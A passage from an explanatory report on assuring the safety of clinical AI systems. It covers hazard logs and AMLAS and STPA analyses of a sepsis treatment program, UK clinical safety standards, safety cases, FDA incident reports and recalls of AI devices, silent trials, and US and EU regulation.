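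Simulated wards come closer to practice. Physicians can examine a simulated patient before prescribing, and unsafe advice harms nobody. In Festor, Nagendran and colleagues' *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), physicians treated a mannequin with an experimenter playing the nurse and the program's advice on a display. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes a similar set-up with safe and unsafe advice for six simulated patients.

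There is much less evidence from use at the bedside. Sivaraman and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody had prospectively tested the AI Clinician in a clinical setting. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, describes most of the evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment as retrospective.

### Writing down a hazard

Safety engineers record hazards in a log, with a row for each. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives an example that could go in one. Electronic records don't capture the fluid a patient loses through the skin and breath, so a program may misjudge the patient's needs and recommend more fluid when the clinician can see that the patient is waterlogged. Here is an invented row for a related gap in the record:

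| Cause | Unsafe action | Consequence | Control | Evidence | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The record omits fluid given before the patient reached intensive care | The program recommends over 240 mL an hour and the doctor gives it | Fluid collects in the lungs and oxygen levels fall | The program gives no fluid advice until a nurse confirms the total received | Past cases replayed with fluid entries deleted, then simulated cases with real nurses | The unit's clinical safety lead |

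The control has to be something that can work or fail. "The doctor remains responsible" doesn't qualify, because it doesn't change what the doctor sees or does. The owner needs the authority to switch the program off if the evidence is unfavorable. Controls can also create new hazards, which need their own rows in the log. For example, if nurses are too busy to confirm the totals, doctors may wait for advice that doesn't come.

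### Two ways to look for hazards

Festor and colleagues followed parts of AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a method developed at the University of York. Its six stages cover the scope of the assessment and the machine-learning component's safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers collect evidence and explain why it is sufficient. The main benefit is that a reader can trace a clinical danger through to a test result. For example, developers turn the danger of giving too much fluid into a limit of 240 mL an hour under stated conditions, then count how often the program exceeds it. The 2022 study did not cover data management or testing in the field.

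System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for dangerous interactions, including those in which every component works as designed. Hagiwara and colleagues applied it to software that helps clinicians diagnose disease, and describe four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the constraints that would prevent the hazards.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what directs whom and what information comes back.
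3. For each action, ask how it could be unsafe if someone takes it, fails to take it or takes it at the wrong time.
4. Work out why that might happen.

The first step shows how easily such an analysis can merely restate hazards as constraints. One hazard is that the clinician relies too heavily on the system, and the matching constraint is that the clinician must not do so. Another constraint requires the clinician's understanding to align with the system's outputs, which would be dangerous if anyone took it to mean agreeing with a wrong output.

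The third step is more productive. Applied to a doctor who adjusts a vasopressor on the AI Clinician's advice, it might produce these cases:

- The doctor doesn't start the drug, because she is waiting for a blood result that the program has already replaced with an estimate.
- The doctor raises the dose because a displaced sensor reports a falsely low pressure.
- The doctor follows advice that is almost four hours old, after the patient has recovered.

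A more accurate policy would not prevent any of these cases. The last could be controlled easily by showing the time of each recommendation and removing it when it expires.

Hagiwara and colleagues, who advocate STPA, rate AMLAS as "minimal" in how explicitly it deals with the interaction between people and AI. Festor and colleagues describe AMLAS as a whole-system approach, but the four hazards in the 2022 study are all doses, and none concerns what a doctor sees, misunderstands or postpones. A hospital needs both kinds of analysis, because Hagiwara and colleagues excluded data quality and algorithm failures from their own and so would have missed the faults that AMLAS is designed to find.

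### Manufacturer and hospital

In England, the standard DCB0129 applies to organisations that make health software, and DCB0160 applies to those that deploy and use it. The 2018 editions of both require a hazard log, a clinical safety case report and a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training. These requirements may have changed since then. Software that counts as a medical device must also meet separate device rules.

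The manufacturer assesses the design and its foreseeable use, then passes its safety case to the hospital. The hospital assesses what the manufacturer can't know, such as staffing, the other software in use and how promptly nurses record fluids. In the invented row, the manufacturer would have to build the feature that blocks fluid advice and show that it works, while the hospital would have to make sure a nurse is free to confirm the total.

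This division makes sense, but it can leave gaps. A manufacturer may assume that doctors will check every dose, and a hospital may assume that the manufacturer has made dangerous doses impossible. Each safety case then depends on a control that the other organisation never provided. To prevent this, the two should review the log together and agree on who is responsible for each control.

### Who names the hazards

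Expert clinicians defined and refined the four hazards in the 2022 study. Relying on clinicians is reasonable for dangerous doses, but bedside nurses are more likely to know which fluids go unrecorded, and former patients can say whether survival with severe disability should earn the full 100 points. Developers have to ask patients about this before they write the reward, because anyone who looks for hazards later will usually take the program's goal as given.

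For *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Sujan, White and colleagues (2022) interviewed four intensive care patients, 13 hospital staff, five technology developers and four regulators about an AI-controlled infusion pump. Some people in each group thought the pump could reduce errors. One patient said that many people would accept a new technology simply because they trust the National Health Service. Patients who assume that someone has already checked a system may raise few concerns when asked in general terms, so it would be better to take them through a specific case. The researchers concluded that developers needed to know more about existing safety standards.

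People who expect to be treated badly may name different hazards. In *Cautious optimism*, Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025) used a robotic triage system as an example when questioning 20 people in the UK, 17 of whom identified with at least one minority or marginalised group. The participants were cautiously positive about medical AI, but all had concerns about harm, including lower standards of care, discrimination, and exclusion because of disability, language or cost. They thought regulators were mainly responsible for addressing these harms.

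Both samples are small, so they can add hazards to a list but can't show how common or serious each one is. They also show that deciding which losses to prevent partly depends on whose interests are considered. Hagiwara and colleagues list clinicians' loss of trust in the system as a loss to prevent, but a patient might welcome that loss of trust if the system is poor.

### A short safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. It starts with a claim that could turn out to be false. For the retrained AI Clinician, the claim might be that showing its advice to doctors in one named intensive care unit will not increase harm from wrong doses of fluids and vasopressors in adults with sepsis. The argument is that the claim is true if the four statements in the table are true.

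| Statement | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The log covers the important dosing hazards | Four hazards from experts and published research | Patients with heart failure or injured lungs, and hazards that nurses and patients would name |
| The program rarely recommends an unsafe dose | 12% fewer unsafe recommendations than doctors' unsafe actions, on past records | A test on this unit's patients, and an explanation of the 18,929 that remain |
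| Doctors catch unsafe advice | Physicians improved poor advice from another program in written cases | The same result with this program, under ordinary time pressure |
| Patients do at least as well as before | Estimates from past records | A trial that follows patients |

The evidence doesn't support the claim. It could support the narrower claim that the unit can safely run the program in a silent trial, because doctors would not see its advice. The trial would supply the test missing from the second row, and the unit could then revise the safety case.

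### Can a safety case be more than paperwork?

Nancy Leveson, the system safety theorist on whom Dobbe draws, has objected to safety cases on the grounds that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. One example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because the people involved assumed that an aircraft that had flown for so long must be safe.

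The AI Clinician's assessment was open to the same bias. Its creators helped choose the hazards, set the penalty and judge the result, and they chose only hazards they could measure with their data. The team deserves credit for publishing the thresholds and counts, which let outsiders see how many unsafe recommendations remained.

One safeguard is to have an independent group with access to the same data argue that the system is unsafe. Another is to write down in advance which results would stop the project, such as a single dose above a fixed limit in the silent trial. The first could become a formality if the reviewers depend on the manufacturer for work, and the second if managers can quietly change the limit.

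A test that applies the same methods to a system known to be dangerous is harder to get around. Gottesman and colleagues did this when they evaluated a policy of never treating anyone. That policy scored well, so they could not trust the score their own policy received. A hospital can ask for the same check on every important piece of evidence in a safety case. If a deliberately bad version of the program would also have passed, the evidence should come out of the case.

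## Incident reports, recalls and oversight after deployment

Developers and hospitals write a safety case before a system goes into use. Afterwards, regulators learn about failures mainly from incident reports and recalls, and the US publishes both. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that the FDA has cleared 1,357 AI-enabled devices, 78% of them in radiology. Most came through the 510(k) pathway, which requires a manufacturer to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, but not that it improves patient outcomes. Much of the evidence about safety therefore has to be gathered after the devices are in use.

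Manufacturers must tell the FDA when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could. Importers and hospitals have reporting duties too, and clinicians and patients can report voluntarily. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

### What 266 reports describe

Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023) read 266 reports from 2015 to 2021 about devices that use machine learning. They classified 43 (16%) as harm, 11 (4%) as near misses, in which a user caught the problem in time, and 175 (66%) as hazards. Of the 43 harm reports, 23 involved extra exposure to X-rays, usually because staff had to repeat a scan. Two reports described deaths, but neither established that an algorithm was responsible. In one, a user had replaced the manufacturer's ultrasound settings, and the scan missed a leaking heart valve. The other was an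 anonymous complaint about an insulin-dosing program, and the manufacturer could not confirm it.

| Where the fault arose | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data entering the device | 218 (82%) | A mammography machine stops in the middle of a scan |
| The algorithm | 25 (9%) | A program misses restricted blood flow after a heart attack |
| The user's settings or positioning | 11 (4%) | A patient's jaw is 1 cm out of place during radiotherapy |
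| Use against the instructions | 7 (3%) | Someone relies on a home heart monitor to rule out a heart attack |

The 82% is weak evidence that algorithms rarely fail. A single mammography device accounts for 184 of the reports, most of them mechanical failures. Without it, the algorithm's share could be as high as 30% (25 of 82). Algorithm errors are also harder to notice. Staff can see when a machine stops, but a scan on which the software missed a tumour looks like any other clear scan until somebody finds the tumour.

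Mistakes in use led to harm in 10 of the 18 reports that described them (56%), while device faults led to harm in 33 of 248 (13%). Reporting rules probably exaggerate the difference, because manufacturers must report malfunctions that could have injured someone, but users' harmless mistakes often go unrecorded.

Five people had heart attacks while a home monitor showed their heart rhythm as normal, and at least one of them delayed going to hospital. The monitor could detect irregular rhythms but not heart attacks. This limit was stated on the label, and the manufacturer blamed the users. The rhythm readings may all have been correct, but a frightened person with chest pain can easily take "normal" to mean that nothing is wrong.

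### Recalls and software versions

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 AI-enabled devices (4.8%) that the FDA authorised between 1995 and August 2024. Half of these recalls came within 458 days of authorisation. Many of the other devices were new, so the share that manufacturers eventually recall will be higher. A recall can be a correction, such as a software fix, that leaves the device on the market.

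Studies report different recall totals depending on the list of devices, the end date and whether they count devices or recalls. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 113 recalls affecting 40 of 691 devices. Healthcare Brew (2025) describes a study that found 182 recall events for 60 devices up to November 2024.

Ren and colleagues found no matching incident report or safety notice for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. The reports and notices they did find described problems with use for 12 devices, problems with software for 11 and problems with output for 10. These problems were not necessarily the reasons for the recalls, so the data can't show that problems with use most often "triggered" recalls, as the researchers claim in their summary. Some of the notices came from European regulators' websites, where manufacturers announce corrective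 actions, so a notice and a recall may be the same event.

The link between recalls and clinical evidence is also uncertain. Manufacturers recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one. But they recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware and 2.1% of standalone software, so hardware may explain part of the gap. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, the estimated chance of recall within a year, after adjustment, was 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without. The intervals mostly overlap (1.2% to 12.7% and 1.6% to 16.8%).

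A device can also change while its name stays the same. In *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024) explain that manufacturers must update their models because scanners, patients and diseases change. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 study by Li and colleagues, which found that 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received software updates. The study also connected incidents and recalls with software defects, but public records only partly link incidents to software versions.

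Suppose version 1 of an image reader makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 scans, and hospitals have used it for 100,000 scans. Version 2 makes such an error once in 1,000 scans, and hospitals have used it for 10,000. Each version has produced 10 errors. If incident reports omit the version, the product appears to make such an error once in 5,500 scans, which hides that the update made these errors ten times as frequent.

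### Why the counts give no rate of harm

The number of reports depends on three quantities:

reports = uses × harm per use × share of harm reported

Suppose hospitals use product A a million times, it causes harm once in 10,000 uses, and they report 10% of the cases. They use product B 20,000 times, it causes harm once in 1,000 uses, and they report half of the cases. Both products have 10 reports, although B causes harm ten times as often per use. MAUDE contains only the reports, not the number of uses or the share of cases reported. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* warns that, because of under-reporting, nobody can use the database to work out how common any type of event is.

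A few products can account for most incident reports. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* linked 823 devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, and the vast majority concerned a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a home blood-glucose monitor. This could mean that the two products are dangerous, that people use them heavily or that their makers report diligently. According to Cohen's (2025) summary, the project concluded that the existing system is insufficient to assess the safety of AI devices.

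Incident reports may not show whether AI contributed to an event. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports and found that AI may have contributed to the event in 108. Another 148 had too little information to tell. AI may therefore have contributed to as many as 256 of the events (60%), or to far fewer.

Incident reports also miss harm that builds up gradually. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, point out that regulators designed reporting schemes for distinct events, whereas a model's performance may erode slowly. The veterans' risk score, for example, drifted over several years without any event that would have prompted a report.

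### A rate with a denominator

The safety review of Penda's assistant in Kenya shows what a proper rate requires. Doctors examined every visit in the sample, whether or not anyone had complained, so the count of harmful advice has a denominator:

115 ÷ 1,469 = 7.8%

If the visits are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 6.5% to 9.2%. With the same denominator, the rate for advice that reached the final notes is 4.6% (67 ÷ 1,469).

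Penda's quality team found no injuries among the 115 patients, so a scheme that collected only injury reports would have received none about this advice. The true injury rate could still have been as high as one in 490 by the 3 ÷ *n* rule applied to the Kenyan trial. The team also looked for injuries only where the reviewers had found harmful advice.

### What a useful report would contain

Sebin and Karaman Sebin list what an incident report should record. The example here is invented:

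| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Product, version and intended use | Chest X-ray reader, version 3.2, for putting urgent scans first |
| Setting and patient group | Emergency department at night, patient aged 82 |
| Input | Portable X-ray of a patient lying down |
| Output and uncertainty | "No urgent finding", 94% confidence |
| User's response | The radiologist left the scan until morning |
| Consequence and severity | Treatment for a collapsed lung began six hours late, and the patient recovered |
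| Correction and recurrence | The hospital stopped using the reader on portable X-rays and found two similar misses |
| Number of uses | 4,100 portable X-rays since the hospital installed version 3.2 |

The report lists three known misses in 4,100 uses, or about one in 1,370. The true rate may be higher because nobody has rechecked the other scans. An investigator can also see that the delay required both a wrong output and a decision to rely on it, and can ask other hospitals specifically about portable X-rays.

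In August 2026, ECRI, a US patient safety non-profit, extended its reporting network so that healthcare providers can report AI-related errors and risks (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). The network could collect reports about software that never reaches MAUDE because the FDA doesn't regulate it. But these reports won't provide error rates unless hospitals also supply the number of times they used the software.

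In the UK, draft guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists tells hospitals to report adverse incidents to the medicines and devices regulator, whatever the vendor does. These incidents include events that almost caused an injury. Reporting independently of the vendor matters because manufacturers filed 241 of the 266 reports that Lyell and colleagues studied, and some manufacturers blamed users.

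### Silent trials, monitoring and withdrawal

A hospital can look for problems before any patient is at risk by running a silent trial, in which the output is hidden from clinicians. The trial can reveal missing data, an unmanageable number of alerts or poor accuracy in a particular group. *Surfacing best practices for AI software development and integration in healthcare* describes work from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, which uses silent trials while it connects software to its systems.

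The length of the trial depends on how common the condition is. To estimate a sensitivity of about 60% to within 10 percentage points, a hospital needs roughly

1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.1² = 92 patients with the condition

If 7% of patients develop the condition, as with sepsis at Michigan, a silent trial needs about 1,300 hospital stays to collect 92 cases. If 0.5% develop it, the trial needs 18,400. A hospital with 1,000 admissions a month would finish the first trial in under six weeks and the second in a year and a half, by which time the manufacturer may have changed the model. A silent trial also can't show whether staff will notice the output or rely on it too much, so the hospital has to study that separately.

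The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging* recommends making a designated person responsible for monitoring after launch. That person would report regularly to the clinical director, with help from clinicians, physicists, engineers and digital safety staff. The draft guidance suggests tracking processing times, failure rates, and follow-up scans and referrals. Those measures would have revealed the rejected photographs and slow connections in Thailand.

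*Implementing quality management systems to close the AI translation gap* adds change control, a standard procedure for handling updates. A hospital might repeat a short silent trial before it accepts a new version. If the new version does worse, Sebin and Karaman Sebin suggest going back to the previous one or suspending the system.

Withdrawing software is harder once care depends on it, as it did in the hospitals that tested Epic's second sepsis model. Hospitals therefore need a routine for working without the software, and staff need to practise it.

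### Many frameworks, little evidence

Hospitals have plenty of advice on how to organise this oversight. Wang, Freeman and Magrabi (2026) searched three databases for *Governance for safe and responsible AI in healthcare organisations* and identified 77 governance frameworks for acute care. Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, and *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* included only 19 from 10,175 records. The totals don't conflict, because the reviews used different search dates and definitions.

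Wang, Freeman and Magrabi, as cited by Sebin and Karaman Sebin, found that many governance frameworks had limited applicability in practice, and called for studies of whether governance has any effect. There is still little evidence that governance reduces harm to patients. Hussein and colleagues found that the frameworks require resources that smaller organisations lack, and proposed five levels of governance so that a hospital can choose steps that suit its resources. Even with enough money, a small hospital has fewer patients from whom to detect a fault, but hospitals that use the same version of a system could pool their results.

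Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, reports that in a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments, nearly all had involved doctors during development and testing, but none described a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight. Yesil doesn't identify the review, so readers can't check how the reviewers chose the studies or what they counted as oversight. Hospitals may also monitor systems without describing this in research articles. The finding is a reason to ask hospitals how they monitor these systems, but it doesn't establish the title's claim that oversight ends at deployment.

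### Device rules in the United States

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. The professional can review the basis for its recommendations and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

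The FDA issued new guidance on these criteria in 2026. SoftwareSeni's *How the FDA Regulates Clinical AI*, a company's summary and not an official text, describes four changes:

- Software for urgent decisions is no longer automatically a device, though urgency still counts as a risk.
- The FDA will generally not enforce device rules on software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate, the decision isn't urgent and the software meets the other criteria.
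- "Medical information" now covers more, including laboratory results and genetic tests.
- Developers must provide accessible documentation of the software's logic and data sources.

AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* discusses a risk predictor that uses inputs such as blood pressure and a blood test. Lotter, an expert quoted in the article, said the FDA would previously have regulated such predictions, and warned that a risk calculator can have a bug or perform poorly. Lighter rules let hospitals adopt useful tools sooner, but manufacturers have no duty to report software failures to the FDA if the software is not a device.

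Some companies also want lighter rules for AI that reads medical images. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* describes a request to exempt manufacturers of some radiology AI from notifying the FDA before sale. According to the petition, the US process is poorly suited to fast-changing software and leads manufacturers to offer narrower products there than in Europe. If the FDA granted the request, safety would depend more on surveillance after sale, which can't currently measure how often harm occurs.

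### The European Union's new dates

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI to the existing rules for medical devices. AuntMinnieEurope's *EU AI Act brings radiology AI oversight into daily practice* reports that the duties will apply to AI regulated as a medical device from 2 August 2028. The Council approved the delay to that date on 29 June 2026. AuntMinnieEurope's *Ethical AI in radiology* lists the main duties as conformity assessment, risk management and monitoring after sale. It also says that all AI medical devices are automatically high-risk, but the Act applies that category only to those that an outside body must assess.

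Manufacturers already have duties under the device rules. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* explains that the maker of a tool that reads X-rays for lung cancer must identify, estimate and reduce its risks, then monitor whether the safeguards work in use. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* finds no specific guidance on testing AI with external data and no standard performance measures, and says the rules may not fully cover drift.

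The AI Act may not close these gaps. According to *Navigating uncharted waters*, the Act gives little detail on how to design a risk-management system, so two companies with nearly identical products could set different limits for acceptable risk. A hospital comparing the products would then have to examine those limits as well as the results.

### Which systems fall outside device rules

The FDA has not publicly ruled on every system described so far, so most of these positions follow from the text of the law:

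| System | Probable position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal and colonoscopy image readers | Device in the US | They analyse medical images |
| Epic's sepsis and deterioration scores | Unclear in the US | It depends on the urgency of the decision and on whether staff can review the basis for the score |
| The care-management cost score and nH Predict | Probably outside in the US | The Cures Act excludes administrative software, including programs that predict use of care from past claims |
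| ChatGPT Health | Unclear in the US | The decision-support exclusion covers only advice to professionals, but OpenAI says the product is not for diagnosis or treatment |
| AI Consult | Outside in Kenya | The regulator decided that it had no remit |

Other laws can apply where device rules don't. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats uses such as emergency triage and public authorities' decisions about who qualifies for healthcare as high-risk, whether or not the software is a device. In the US, an insurer's program must follow Medicare's coverage rules, but those don't require anyone to report its errors to the FDA. Researchers found the fault in the care-management score because they had access to a hospital's records, and most of the public information about nH Predict comes from journalists, a lawsuit and a Senate inquiry.
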